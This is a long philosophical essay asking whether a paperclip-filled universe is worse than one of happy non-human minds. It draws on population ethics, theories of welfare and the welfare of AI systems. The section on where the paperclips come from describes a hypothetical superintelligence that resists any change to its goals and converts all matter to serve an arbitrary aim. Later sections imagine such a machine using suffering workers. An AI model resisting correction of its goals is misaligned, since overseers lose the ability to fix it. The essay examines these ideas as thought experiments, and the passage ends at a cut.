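# Is a Universe of Paperclips Worse than a Universe of Happy Non-Human Minds?

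## The futures being compared and how the question arose

This thought experiment about what makes the far future good or bad compares two futures in which humanity has died out. In one, a machine has turned all the matter within its reach into paperclips, and nobody is left to enjoy anything. In the other, a civilisation of non-human beings lives off the same matter, and its members are mostly happy. The comparison is interesting largely because the seemingly obvious choice, the happy civilisation, rests on many separate beliefs, many of which philosophers dispute.

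### Four futures

This report compares the two futures in the question with two others. In the *paperclip universe*, a machine has turned all reachable matter into something pointless, and no minds remain except perhaps its own. In the *alien universe*, there are no humans, and the same matter supports a non-human civilisation containing much happiness. "Alien" here includes extraterrestrials and also minds that run on computers and have nothing human in their ancestry. The *human-guided universe* is shaped by what humans would want after long and well-informed reflection, and its inhabitants may or may not be biologically human. The *lifeless universe* is rock, gas and starlight, with no minds and no machine at work. It is the zero point, so a future counts as good if it is better than this one and bad if it is worse.

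A fair comparison keeps everything else the same. Each future has the same amount of matter and lasts equally long, so none is better just because it is bigger. Humans must also disappear from the paperclip universe and the alien universe by the same cause. In the usual story, the paperclip machine kills everyone, which is a terrible wrong whatever it then does with the atoms. If the killing happened in only one future, it could decide the comparison by itself, and we would learn nothing about paperclips or aliens. So suppose that a plague kills every human, making the human loss the same in both futures. In one, an automated factory that nobody switched off then spreads from Earth through the galaxy. In the other, travellers from a distant star find the planets empty and settle them.

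Two further stipulations are less obvious. The first is that life must not start again in the lifeless universe, or it stops being a zero point. In a 2013 forum thread, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, several people preferred the empty option largely because life might re-evolve there. The second is that the paperclip universe must be barren. Venkat Arun has argued that it might not be, because relentless paperclip production could lead to exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps even culture as side effects. Arun may be right, but a factory complex in which happy minds had evolved would belong with the alien universe here. The argument therefore affects how likely a barren future is, but not how good or bad it would be.

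The question in this report is which future is better, a separate question from what anyone should do. A mother may believe that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still be right to pull her own child out of the river first. Similarly, someone can rank the alien universe above the paperclip universe, or even level with the human-guided one, and hold that nobody may sacrifice living humans to bring it about. Rights and loyalties can forbid an act that would lead to the better result. The ranking matters most to what people should do when no such rights or loyalties apply. For example, the last survivor of the plague might be able to reach a switch that would shut the factory down and leave the planets free for the travellers. If the alien universe is better, the survivor has a reason to use the switch.

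### Where the paperclips come from

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses paperclips in two examples about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The first example illustrates the claim that such an intellect need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the later example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

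An agent of this kind resists changes to its goals because it judges every option, including rewriting its goals, by the goals it has now. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that a successor with different goals would make fewer paperclips, so it leaves its goals alone. Greater intelligence would not change this, because the machine would use it to get paperclips.

It is less clear who thought of the example first. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, at one time credited Bostrom's paper. It later credited conversations around 2003 between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, and after that a message by Yudkowsky to the Extropians' mailing list, a meeting place for futurists.

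A more exact definition appears in Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. The machine takes whichever action it expects to lead to the highest score, and the score adds up the lifetimes of all the paperclips that ever exist. If clip number *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, the total is

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Under the machine's formula, ten clips that last a year score the same as one clip that lasts ten years. The score has no upper limit, and the trillionth clip adds as much as the first, so the machine can always raise its score by making more clips, and it leaves nothing else intact. The formula doesn't count anybody's welfare, so the machine treats happy and suffering minds alike, as matter that could be made into paperclips.

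Yudkowsky later came to prefer "molecular squiggles" as the example, for reasons given in GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. Many readers thought the story was about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. That would be an outer alignment failure, in which humans give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has said that he meant to illustrate an inner alignment failure, in which humans give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from the outside. The new name prevents the misreading because nobody would ask for a galaxy of tiny molecular shapes. Bostrom's version does encourage this misreading, since it places the mistake in the design of the goal system and ends by warning people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence.

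The comparison of futures depends on what "paperclip" means, not on how the machine got its goal. Arbital defines a paperclip as a configuration of matter that would seem worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, meaning one ready to see worth in strange beings and their ways of life. The clips are therefore worthless by stipulation. If some kind of object turned out to have value, it would no longer be a paperclip in this sense, and the example would need a different object.

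### Why critics heard human chauvinism

Some of the standard wording is much less careful. The entry on the squiggle maximizer describes a machine that values something *humans* would consider almost worthless, and concludes that an all-powerful AI will destroy most of the future's potential "from a human perspective" unless it has something close to *human* values. A reader could easily conclude that human taste determines all value, and that anything that doesn't suit it is as worthless as paperclips.

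Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, opens with the claim that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals in detail. Yudkowsky then imagines a critic who finds this provincial and bigoted. The critic can easily picture a galactic civilisation of agents who are nothing like humans and who find great value and interest in their own goals, and asks why the future should stay tied to the prejudices of one four-limbed species. This is more or less how the idea of a universe of happy non-human minds entered the discussion.

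The critic's suspicion has a historical basis. Yudkowsky concedes in GreaterWrong's *Cosmopolitan value* that people have many times met strangers, found their ways repugnant or merely confusing, and later come to care about them and called the change moral progress. Someone who has learned from this history will be wary of anyone who wants to keep humans in control of the future.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky replies that a civilisation of strange beings with pleasures no human could understand is what the future looks like if things go *right*, so the critic's objection doesn't apply to his view. He expects a future that doesn't inherit human morals to be dull and pointless. On this account, the two sides agree about whom to care for but differ in their forecasts.

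Taken literally, that answer implies that the alien universe would be far better than the paperclip universe, and its only objection is that the alien universe is unlikely to come about by default. It also shows that the usual choice between human values and paperclips hardly tests anyone's attitude to other minds, since the paperclip universe contains no one, or at most a single machine. A better test of that attitude is to compare happy aliens with paperclips, with humans absent from both universes.

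### Three views about which futures count

The debate has three recurring positions on the value of non-human futures, and people often argue for one with premises that support another.

On the *impartial view*, a given amount of happiness is worth the same whoever has it. An hour of contentment in a creature with eight arms counts as much as an equally deep hour in a human. Someone could accept this view and still deny that adding new happy beings makes a universe better, on the grounds that nobody would have missed out if those beings had never existed.

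On the *human-values view*, a future is good only to the extent that it realises what humans value, whether or not any humans exist in it. If humans, on reflection, value the happiness of all creatures, then this view and the impartial view will often rank futures alike, though for different reasons. The two views disagree about a kind of happiness that humans would not care about even after they fully understood it.

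The *human-presence view* is stronger. It holds that a future has worth only if humans or their heirs are in it.

The human-values view easily turns into the human-presence view, as an example shows. Suppose octopus-like creatures on a distant planet, who have never heard of Earth, spread through the galaxy. They love their young, tell jokes, make music and spend centuries on hard problems because they enjoy solving them. The claim that "only human-valued futures matter" could mean that only futures containing the things humans value matter. On that reading, the octopus future is very valuable, because humans value affection, humour, music and curiosity. The claim could also mean that a future matters only if humans are there to value it, which would make the octopus future worthless.

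People who conflate the two futures tend to start with the paperclips. A speaker points out that a galaxy of paperclips contains nothing anyone could care about, and the listener agrees. The speaker then concludes that any future without humanity is worthless, including one full of happy octopuses. The example doesn't support this conclusion, because the paperclip galaxy lacks love, music and every other good thing as well as humans, so it can't show which absence makes a future worthless.

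Yudkowsky's sentence about inheriting human morals can be misread in the same way, because it is about where a future comes from, and the octopuses' future does not come from human morals. Read with the reply to the critic, the sentence combines the human-values view with a prediction that futures with other origins will rarely contain much of what humans value.

### What makes a life go well

So far, "happy" has been shorthand for a broader idea that philosophers call *welfare*, which is how well a life goes for the being that lives it. They have three standard theories of what welfare consists of.

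The oldest theory is hedonism, which defines welfare as pleasure minus pain. On this view, a lizard-like creature that spends a long life basking on warm stone, comfortable and unafraid, has a good life. Its life would be better if the basking felt better.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the being gets what it wants. A mathematician might want above all for a certain conjecture to be proved, work on it miserably for forty years, and die a week before a colleague finishes the proof, without ever feeling any satisfaction about it. On a simple desire theory, the proof still made her life go better, because she wanted the proof rather than the feeling.

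According to objective-list theories, certain things, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. A man whose upbringing left him without any curiosity might be cheerful, know almost nothing about the world, and have no wish to know more. A hedonist would see nothing missing from his life, and neither would a desire theorist who takes the man's wishes as they stand. An objective-list theorist would say his life is worse because he lacks knowledge.

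These theories and the three views answer different questions. A theory of welfare specifies what is good for a being, while on the impartial view the same amount of welfare counts equally in anyone, so an impartial person can hold any of the three theories. But each theorist needs different information to compare the universes. A hedonist can largely judge the value of the alien universe from its description, which already includes the inhabitants' happiness. A desire theorist also has to know whether they get what they want, and an objective-list theorist whether they have friends and understand anything. On a desire theory, the paperclip universe may contain some welfare too, since it contains, or once contained, an agent whose only desire was satisfied on an enormous scale.

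### The judgement as a chain of steps

The verdict that the alien universe is better than the paperclip universe rests on five claims:

1. The paperclip universe is worth about nothing, the same as the lifeless universe.
2. New happiness adds value to a universe, even when nobody was waiting for it.
3. The happiness of non-human beings counts.
4. Some standard ranks the futures, and the ranking holds up when people ask whose standard it is.
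5. Amounts of happiness in very different minds are comparable, at least roughly.

Someone who denies that new happiness adds value, or that non-human happiness counts, loses the main reason for preferring the alien universe and may conclude that the two futures are equally good. The paperclip universe would be better only if it contained something of real value, such as a satisfied maximiser whose satisfaction matters a great deal, or if the alien civilisation held more misery than its happiness could outweigh.

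The claim about comparing amounts can look unnecessary, because any positive quantity beats zero. But a whole civilisation will contain suffering along with its happiness, and only some weighing of the one against the other can show that the total is positive. The order of the futures also leaves open how far apart they are. Write V for the value of a future, with the lifeless universe at 0, and let

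r = V(alien universe) / V(human-guided universe)

If r is 0.9, a galaxy that goes to the aliens holds nine tenths of the value it would have held under human guidance. If r is 0.001, the alien universe is still better than the paperclip universe, but it is about a thousand times closer in value to the paperclip universe than to the human-guided one. Someone who believes the lower figure can accept all five claims, firmly prefer the happy aliens, and still regard both futures as an almost total loss.

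## What a universe of paperclips is worth

The claim that the paperclip universe is worth about nothing, the same as the lifeless universe, is more doubtful than it seems. The clips are worthless by definition, but the machine used up mountains, ringed planets and nebulae to make them, and some philosophers have thought such things valuable even when nobody sees them. The machine may also still exist. If it counts as someone, its life can go well or badly, and that could make the universe's value positive or negative.

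### Beauty that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that nothing could be good apart from some mind. Among the things people commonly call good, he found none that seemed good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". On his view, a beautiful valley is good because someone can look at it. He added that when people call beauty objective, they mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, which doesn't imply that a valley would be beautiful if there had never been any minds. He expected people to agree, once they saw the alternatives clearly, that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only for what they add to happiness or to the excellence of human life. He expected this even of artists who devote their lives to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, and of scholars who care more about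 the growth of knowledge than about who ends up knowing it.

G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, quoted this passage at length to attack it. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asks the reader to imagine a world with everything on Earth that people most admire, its mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, all in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest possible world, "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever can, so nobody will enjoy the one or be sickened by the other. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist. He also thinks that anyone who could produce one of the two, and could do nothing more useful, would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.

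If Moore is right that unseen beauty has value, the paperclip universe is worth less than nothing. The comparison sets zero at a lifeless universe, which is full of scenery, and the machine has replaced all of that scenery with paperclips. The loss would be slight, though. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) quotes a later passage in which Moore called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of somebody's being conscious of it.

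The example may also be unreliable, because it is very hard to imagine a world without imagining what it would be like to look at it. Moore fills his ugly world with whatever is "most disgusting to us", and filth disgusts us because we can smell it and catch diseases from it. A reader who pictures the heap still reacts as someone who could smell it. The preference for the beautiful world may then be only a preference about which of the two to visit, and we could infer nothing from it about the value of a world that nobody can visit.

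Few of Moore's claims met as much resistance as this one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, and Moore did not hold it for long. Near the end of *Principia Ethica* he already allowed that beauty alone might have no value. In *Ethics* (1912) he wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942, as Lamb reports, he held that a state of affairs can be good only if its existence entails that somebody is having an experience, which agrees with Sidgwick on the point that matters for the paperclips.

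Someone who follows Moore in this retreat can still care a great deal about beauty. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have alone. Suppose a vague pleasant feeling is worth 1, a painting that nobody sees is worth 0, and a person's delight in looking at the painting is worth 5. The parts add up to 1, so the other 4 comes from their combination. The painting adds a lot of value, but only when someone sees it, and the same could be true of a galaxy's scenery.

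### The last man and the buried museums

A better-known example comes from the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. In 1973 Routley imagined the last man alive after the collapse of the world. Before he dies, the man kills every animal and plant he can reach, and we can suppose he does so painlessly. Routley was attacking a principle he saw as central to Western ethics, that people may do as they please so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man seems to satisfy this principle, since there are no other people to harm, but Routley thought the man still acts wrongly.

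Lamb points out that Routley did not conclude in 1973 that forests have value when nobody is left to enjoy them. His last man example concerned a wrong act, and an act can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the value of its result. The last man's act might be wrong simply because it is vandalism. Routley anticipated this objection with a second version, in which a large last generation, sterile from radiation, humanely kills the wild animals and clears the forests for what it considers good reasons, such as keeping everyone fed and employed. He thought they too behaved badly.

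Neither version applies easily to the paperclip universe. Both include animals, which have lives to lose, so they don't test whether anything has value in the absence of minds. And when an automated factory does the damage, there is no vandal to blame. To bear on the paperclip universe, the example has to involve only mindless things, and the outcome has to be worse no matter who or what caused it.

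Two of Routley's early readers came closer to such a case. Stanley Benn supposed that the whole human species was certain to perish next Christmas Day, and suggested that anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed too. Don Mannison, who discussed someone about to die who destroys a forest, didn't share this kind of intuition and declared that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". He also asked what anyone could say to a person who lacked the intuition, other than that the person had failed to see what others saw. His complaint is fair, because an argument that consists of an intuition gives people who don't share it little reason to accept its conclusion. Lamb doubts that many people share Benn's.

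The 2013 thread *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* contains an even cleaner test. Two lifeless planets look like plain rock at a glance, but one has replicas of every museum and library on Earth deep inside it, where nobody will ever find them. The question is whether that planet is worth more than the other. One participant would choose it, all else being equal, but would give it up to save five dollars. Another saw no difference, provided that nothing would ever take the planet apart and discover what was inside.

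Five dollars is very little to pay for all the art and learning of humanity, and even the faint preference that remains may come from the difficulty of believing that nobody will ever dig. The planet lacks a mind of any kind, which is different from being out of human reach. A happy child in a galaxy too distant for any signal to reach us is as far beyond our experience as the buried museums, yet her life still goes well for her.

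### Good for whom?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's theory of goodness would explain why a universe without anyone in it contains nothing good. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she argues that whatever is good is good for someone, so goodness is a relation and no object can have it alone. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it meets the rabbit's nutritional needs. If carrots were simply good, and creatures did well by having good things, a carrot would also be good for a cat. Friendship is likewise good for people but would do little for a solitary animal like a tortoise. On this account, value began with life, and a sunset on a dead planet is neither good nor bad.

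The someone has to be conscious, at least for final goods, the ones worth pursuing as ends. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, holds that only beings with conscious selves have such goods. On her account, these goods appeared when animals evolved, because an animal acts to get what keeps it working well. Korsgaard (2013), in *The Relational Nature of the Good*, observes that hedonists also think final goods exist because conscious animals do, but treat goodness as a property that pleasant experiences have in themselves.

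The difference between Korsgaard's view and hedonism matters when we compare the paperclips with a universe of happy aliens. A hedonist can say that the aliens' universe contains more of what is good. Korsgaard rejects such totals, because adding up goods that belong to different creatures detaches them from the creatures they are good for. She also considers two worlds with entirely different populations, one peaceful and prosperous, the other crowded and violent. The peaceful world isn't better for anyone, so we seem to have no grounds for calling it better at all. Korsgaard admits that this seems wildly counterintuitive and tries to answer the worry. Her principle can be used to argue that unseen sunsets are worthless, but it also threatens the value of the aliens' universe, since the aliens are better off in that universe than in no universe only if it makes sense to compare the two.

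The paperclips might also be good or bad for people who are dead. The simple desire theory counts a proof as good for a dead mathematician who never saw it, so the buried museums could be good for their builders, if the builders wanted them to last. The person who opened the 2013 thread preferred the paperclip machine to nothing for a similar reason. Paperclips are a human invention, so a universe of them would be a kind of memorial to humanity that might last until the stars burn out. But many of the dead also loved mountains, and few can have wanted the galaxy turned into paperclips. If their wishes count, a universe of paperclips is probably slightly worse than a lifeless one left alone.

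### How well the maximiser's life goes

Participants in the thread mainly debated the value of the machine itself. Under option A, every living thing dies and only an intelligent paperclip maximiser survives. Under option B, the maximiser dies too. One participant argued that A could be better than B because a maximiser might fare reasonably well under several theories of welfare, though A would still be far worse than the best use of the same resources. Others found this baffling, and one predicted "an absence of any there there".

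On the simplest desire theory, the maximiser's life seems to go well, because it gets a galaxy full of the paperclips it wants. Another participant replied that unsatisfied desires should count too. A machine that has converted everything within reach might also want to convert regions it can never get to, and if every unsatisfied desire makes its life worse, its life could be bad overall.

Its choices cannot tell us which of these descriptions is correct. Let U again be the total lifetime of all the clips, and let M be the largest total that anything could have achieved with all the matter there is, in reach or out of it. Now compare two machines with these scores:

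- Machine 1 maximises U.
- Machine 2 maximises U − M.

Subtracting a fixed number from every option's score never changes which option scores highest, so the two machines make the same choices in every situation. Yet Machine 1 has a positive score from its first clip and looks increasingly satisfied, while Machine 2 stays below zero unless it achieves a perfect result and looks permanently frustrated. A desire theorist needs some further fact to decide between these descriptions.

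For people, there is usually a difference between an unfulfilled desire and a frustrated one. A woman who would like as many friends as possible isn't worse off for each of the billions of strangers she'll never meet, because she doesn't mind about them, but she would mind if her closest friend stopped calling. If the maximiser minds about the galaxies it can't reach, its life contains frustration. But minding seems to be a feeling, and the simple desire theory was supposed to work without feelings.

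The theory also needs a rule about which desires affect how well a person's life goes. Derek Parfit imagined someone who meets a sick stranger on a train, hopes for the stranger's recovery, and never hears of him again. Years later the stranger recovers, but it would be odd to say that this makes the well-wisher's life go better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life. Most of the maximiser's desires are about clips on distant planets, and they would be satisfied just as well if another machine made the clips. On the restricted theory, almost none of its success would count as welfare.

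Under hedonism, the value of a universe of paperclips depends entirely on how the machine making them works inside. It might get something like pleasure from each clip, or it might run on something more like dread. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against inferring happiness from the reward function, the part of a machine that scores how well it is doing. If a high score were happiness, a paperclipper would be blissful, but so would an ordinary electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" whenever it was set to "pleasure". Swapping the labels would then turn the switch's bliss into agony without changing its wiring.

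So a hedonist needs evidence about whether the machine feels anything and, if it does, whether the feeling is pleasant. Even if it feels pleasure, the total might be small. A maximiser that has finished its work keeps only enough of itself running to guard the paperclips, and it has turned nearly all the matter that could have supported happy lives into paperclips. Its pleasure could rival that of a whole civilisation only if that pleasure increased with the number of paperclips.

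The maximiser does better on theories that value achievement. One participant in the thread chose option A because the maximiser would have to solve many hard problems in physics and logistics, and would achieve the sort of triumphs one might wish for a descendant of humanity. Whether these triumphs are worth anything depends on how much of an achievement's value comes from its goal. Suppose a man spends thirty years building a perfect matchstick model of his garage, and invents three new kinds of glue along the way. Some people would admire his skill and persistence whatever they thought of the model. Others would call it a sad waste of talent, and would find the same waste sadder on the scale of a galaxy.

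It also depends on whether achievement is on the list of goods at all. Moore's list leaves it out, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never saw any intrinsic value in it. The great goods in *Principia Ethica* are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. The maximiser loves nobody, and it doesn't enjoy beautiful things but only uses them as raw material.

One critic in the thread rejected all this and called the maximiser's life not worth living, about as repugnant as the life of a cow that wants to be eaten. When asked how to judge such a thing, the critic suggested asking whether one would enjoy living that life oneself. Another participant replied that by this logic a lover of chocolate ice cream should refuse to buy his friends vanilla. The critic thought a friend who asks for cocaine was a better comparison. But cocaine is a worry because it harms the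 friend by standards the friend shares, such as staying alive and solvent. Nobody in the thread named a similar standard by which paperclips harm a paperclip maximiser. The critic's test measures how a human would fare in the machine's place, not how the machine fares.

### Whether welfare needs consciousness

Several of these verdicts depend on whether a being that feels nothing can have welfare. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it may. They note that all the major theories make welfare depend partly on a being's mental life, which includes its beliefs and desires. On many theories, a desire is a state that plays a certain role, such as combining with beliefs to produce action, and a machine can have such a state. If getting what it desires is good for a being, a machine with desires has welfare. They conclude that a wide range of theories of mind, combined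 with leading theories of welfare, imply that some existing AI systems have welfare, though they don't claim to have proved that these systems do. If today's systems have welfare, then presumably so would a paperclip maximiser, whose desire governs everything it does.

Another argument for the same conclusion is that consciousness alone seems to add too little. Imagine a being that feels nothing but has projects and works for years to carry them out. Now give it one experience, a uniform, unchanging field of white unconnected with anything it does. If consciousness is all that welfare requires, adding this experience turns a being for which nothing could be good or bad into one whose projects matter. It's strange that an experience unconnected with those projects could make them matter.

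David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who see, think and pursue goals consciously but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He finds it monstrous to suggest that one might kill a Vulcan to save time on a journey, and concludes that a being can matter morally without being able to enjoy or suffer, though he thinks it must be conscious. A Vulcan-like maximiser would therefore be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake, and switching it off might wrong it. But it wouldn't follow that its life is good, or that a universe is better for containing it.

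Critics of the idea that a machine without feelings can have welfare have focused on what counts as a desire. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about a radio's being on. It seems absurd that each radio he turns on improves his life. As *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains, many desire theorists deal with compulsions by counting only genuine desires, and if genuine desire is essentially connected with experience, then machines that lack experience have no welfare. L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood have defended desire theories that suggest a similar conclusion, because they require a person to be satisfied by an outcome, or to have found it attractive, and not just to have been disposed to bring it about.

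The paperclip maximiser looks very like Quinn's man with the radios, but on a larger scale. Its defender could answer that a being without feelings might still judge one outcome better than another and pursue the better one for that reason, as a Vulcan presumably does. Whether the maximiser makes such judgements or merely ranks outcomes by a number is as unclear as whether it feels anything.

Recent work has mostly been critical of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Fanciullo (2025), in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?*, argues that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theory and the objective list do not imply that today's systems have welfare. Other critics doubt that these systems have beliefs and desires. That doubt has less force against the maximiser, which by stipulation pursues one goal consistently for billions of years. Veit's objection in *Is consciousness required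 for AI welfare?* (2026) does apply to the maximiser. He holds that the case for welfare without consciousness fails, and that its implications are harder to accept than the odd results its defenders find in the opposing view. It is at least as strange for the success of a machine that feels nothing to make a galaxy better as it is for an idle white field to make a being matter.

Experiments can't easily settle this. The tests in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) rest on the assumption that satisfying preferences goes together with faring well, even in an AI. We already know what the maximiser prefers, so testing its preferences wouldn't resolve the disagreement about that assumption.

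Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, uses an example to show that a system's success may reveal little about what is going on inside it. In the example, a time machine carries out a random series of actions and checks whether a chosen outcome has occurred. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries another random series. If the chosen outcome is a universe full of paperclips, a random series might produce it once in a trillion trillion attempts, and the machine erases every attempt that fails. In the history that survives, factories go up in the right places, probes set off for the right stars, and all sabotage happens to fail. This looks like the work of a brilliant planner, but the machine never plans, learns or thinks.

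The example is a problem for any theory on which wanting something just means reliably bringing it about. On such a theory, the time machine wants paperclips and gets what it wants on a galactic scale, but there is plainly no one there to benefit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that desires require inner states that represent the world and guide action, which the time machine lacks.

However, the example can't show that a real maximiser would be unconscious. Nobody can build the time machine, and a machine without endless retries has to find good plans by modelling the world, remembering what happened and comparing options. Conscious beings also do these things, and nobody yet knows whether doing them well enough brings experience with it. The answer also matters for alien civilisations whose members may feel nothing, and for Matthew Barnett's wider argument that a future run by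 unaligned AIs could hold considerable value.

### Workers that suffer

A single unhappy machine would make the paperclip universe slightly worse than a lifeless one. But a maximiser that works across a galaxy needs an enormous number of parts, including robots that mine and repair, and programs that search for better designs. If those parts can suffer, the maximiser is more like a vast population than a single mind, and the paperclip universe could be much worse than a lifeless one even though it has no civilisation.

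Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who study risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, have described how this could happen. Pain steers animals away from damage and seems to exist in at least all vertebrates, which suggests that it may be one of the simpler ways to protect a body. A superintelligence might use pain to protect its robots too. Humans would have some reason to hold back because they evolved to feel for one another, but a machine with no equals to get along with would use whatever worked best. It might also run detailed simulations of living creatures to learn something useful, as one participant in the 2013 thread feared, and those creatures might suffer too.

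Small amounts of suffering add up at this scale. Suppose the maximiser's own life is worth +1,000,000 units of welfare and each worker's suffering is worth −0.001. A billion workers would cancel the maximiser's welfare. The galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, so one worker for every hundred stars would be enough.

How likely this is depends largely on how simple a process can be and still suffer. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, takes seriously the possibility that even quite simple programs have some morally relevant form of it. If he is right, almost any large industrial system would contain suffering somewhere. If suffering requires something as elaborate as a certain kind of self-model, most workers would feel nothing, and the machine would have no reason to add such a model. Evolution had to work with nerves and chemicals, and an engineer who can start from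 scratch may have a more efficient option.

Workers that can suffer could presumably also feel pleasure, and a maximiser indifferent to both might use pleasure as readily as pain. The value of the universe would then depend on how pleasure weighs against pain. Sidgwick, like most hedonists of his time, thought that a pleasure is exactly as good as an equally intense pain is bad, so an even mixture would come to zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore disagreed and considered pain a very great evil but pleasure only a minor good. On his view, an even mixture would make the universe worse than an empty one.

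The table below gives the value of the paperclip universe under each theory, taking the lifeless universe as zero and assuming that the workers feel nothing. If they suffered, the value would be lower on every view that counts suffering and adds it up.

| Theory | Maximiser feels nothing | Maximiser is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Zero | Positive or negative, depending on its balance of pleasure and pain; zero if it feels neither |
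| Simple desire theory | Positive or negative, depending on what counts as frustration | The same |
| Desire theory that requires feeling | Zero | Positive if it is satisfied, negative if it is frustrated |
| Objective list that includes achievement | Positive if achievement needs no experience, otherwise zero | Positive, unless devotion to a worthless goal counts as a bad |
| Moore in 1903, with unseen beauty as a good | Slightly negative | Slightly negative, unless the machine's own experiences outweigh the lost scenery |
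| Korsgaard's view that all good is good for someone | Neither good nor bad | Good or bad for the maximiser alone |

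## Whether adding happy strangers makes a universe better

If the paperclip factory feels nothing, its universe is worth roughly zero, and the alien universe is better if it is worth more than zero. Philosophers disagree about whether happy lives are enough to make it so. The aliens exist in only one of the two futures, so nobody in the paperclip universe has lost anything or is waiting to be born. Some philosophers conclude that a universe is no worse for lacking happy aliens, and a few think it is better without them.

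In the original story, the travellers who settle the empty planets are already alive, and arriving to find only paperclips would be bad for them. To set that harm aside, suppose throughout that the ship has no crew. Its builders died out long ago, and it carries only the instructions for growing more of their kind. If the last survivor of the plague switches the factory off, the ship will land and grow a population that totals ten billion over its whole history. Nine billion of these aliens would have good lives, worth +50 each, and one billion would have wretched lives, worth −50 each. If the factory keeps running, it will turn the ship into paperclips. Zero marks the point at which a life stops being worth living, and we assume that such numbers make sense for alien lives.

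### A loss without a loser

People usually explain why one outcome is worse than another by pointing to someone for whom it is worse. A burst dam is a disaster because it harms the families downstream. If nobody had settled the valley, the same flood would have harmed no one. The paperclip universe is like the unsettled valley, so anyone who thinks it worse than the alien universe needs a principle that allows an outcome to be worse without being worse for anyone.

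Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts two kinds of principle. An impersonal principle might be that we should increase happiness, whoever has it. A person-affecting principle might be that it is better to do what benefits people. The impersonal principle clearly favours the happy non-human minds over the paperclips, but the person-affecting one does so only if creating someone counts as benefiting them.

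Totalism is the simplest impersonal view. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, defines it as the view that the better of two states of affairs is always the one with the greater sum of well-being. If *n* beings have an average well-being of *w*, the value is

V = n × w

The average alien's welfare is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, so the alien universe is worth +400 billion, which makes it much better than the lifeless universe.

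The best-known objection to totalism is the Repugnant Conclusion. Totalism implies that a universe of 401 billion aliens at +1, with lives barely worth living, would be better than the universe in the example. Many people reject totalism because of this. But the objection is to trading the quality of lives for their number, and no such trade arises when the alternative is paperclips. Someone can find the crowded universe repugnant and still think that ten billion mostly good lives are better than none. Greaves also describes a series of proofs that no theory of this kind can satisfy every condition people find compelling, so one unwelcome result can't be enough to reject a theory.

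### Happier than what?

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. He preferred the larger one, but admitted he wouldn't know how to argue with someone who didn't. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that there was nothing to argue about, because the size of a population is a matter of taste.

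Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier, and Narveson thinks the Fervians should be unimpressed. He thinks parents make the same mistake if they claim to increase the general happiness just by having a happy child. The child isn't happier than it was before birth, since it didn't exist then, and nobody else need be happier either. He concludes that a universe with people would not be morally better than one without. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) quotes his 1973 statement of the idea: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

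The Fervian example is a little unfair to totalists. The Martians were already happy on Mars, so moving a border adds no happiness to the universe, and a totalist would also reject the king's claim. But a new child does add happiness, so Narveson's conclusion also depends on the claim that an outcome can be better only if it is better *for* someone.

That claim is difficult to defend when the populations differ completely, as they do in Korsgaard's peaceful and violent worlds. On a view called necessitarianism, only those who will exist whatever we choose count, so a future of bliss and a future of agony rank equally if they have no inhabitants in common. Greaves uses cases of bliss and hell to argue against several person-affecting theories, and it's hard to see how a theory that is indifferent between the two could be right.

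### Why misery might count when happiness does not

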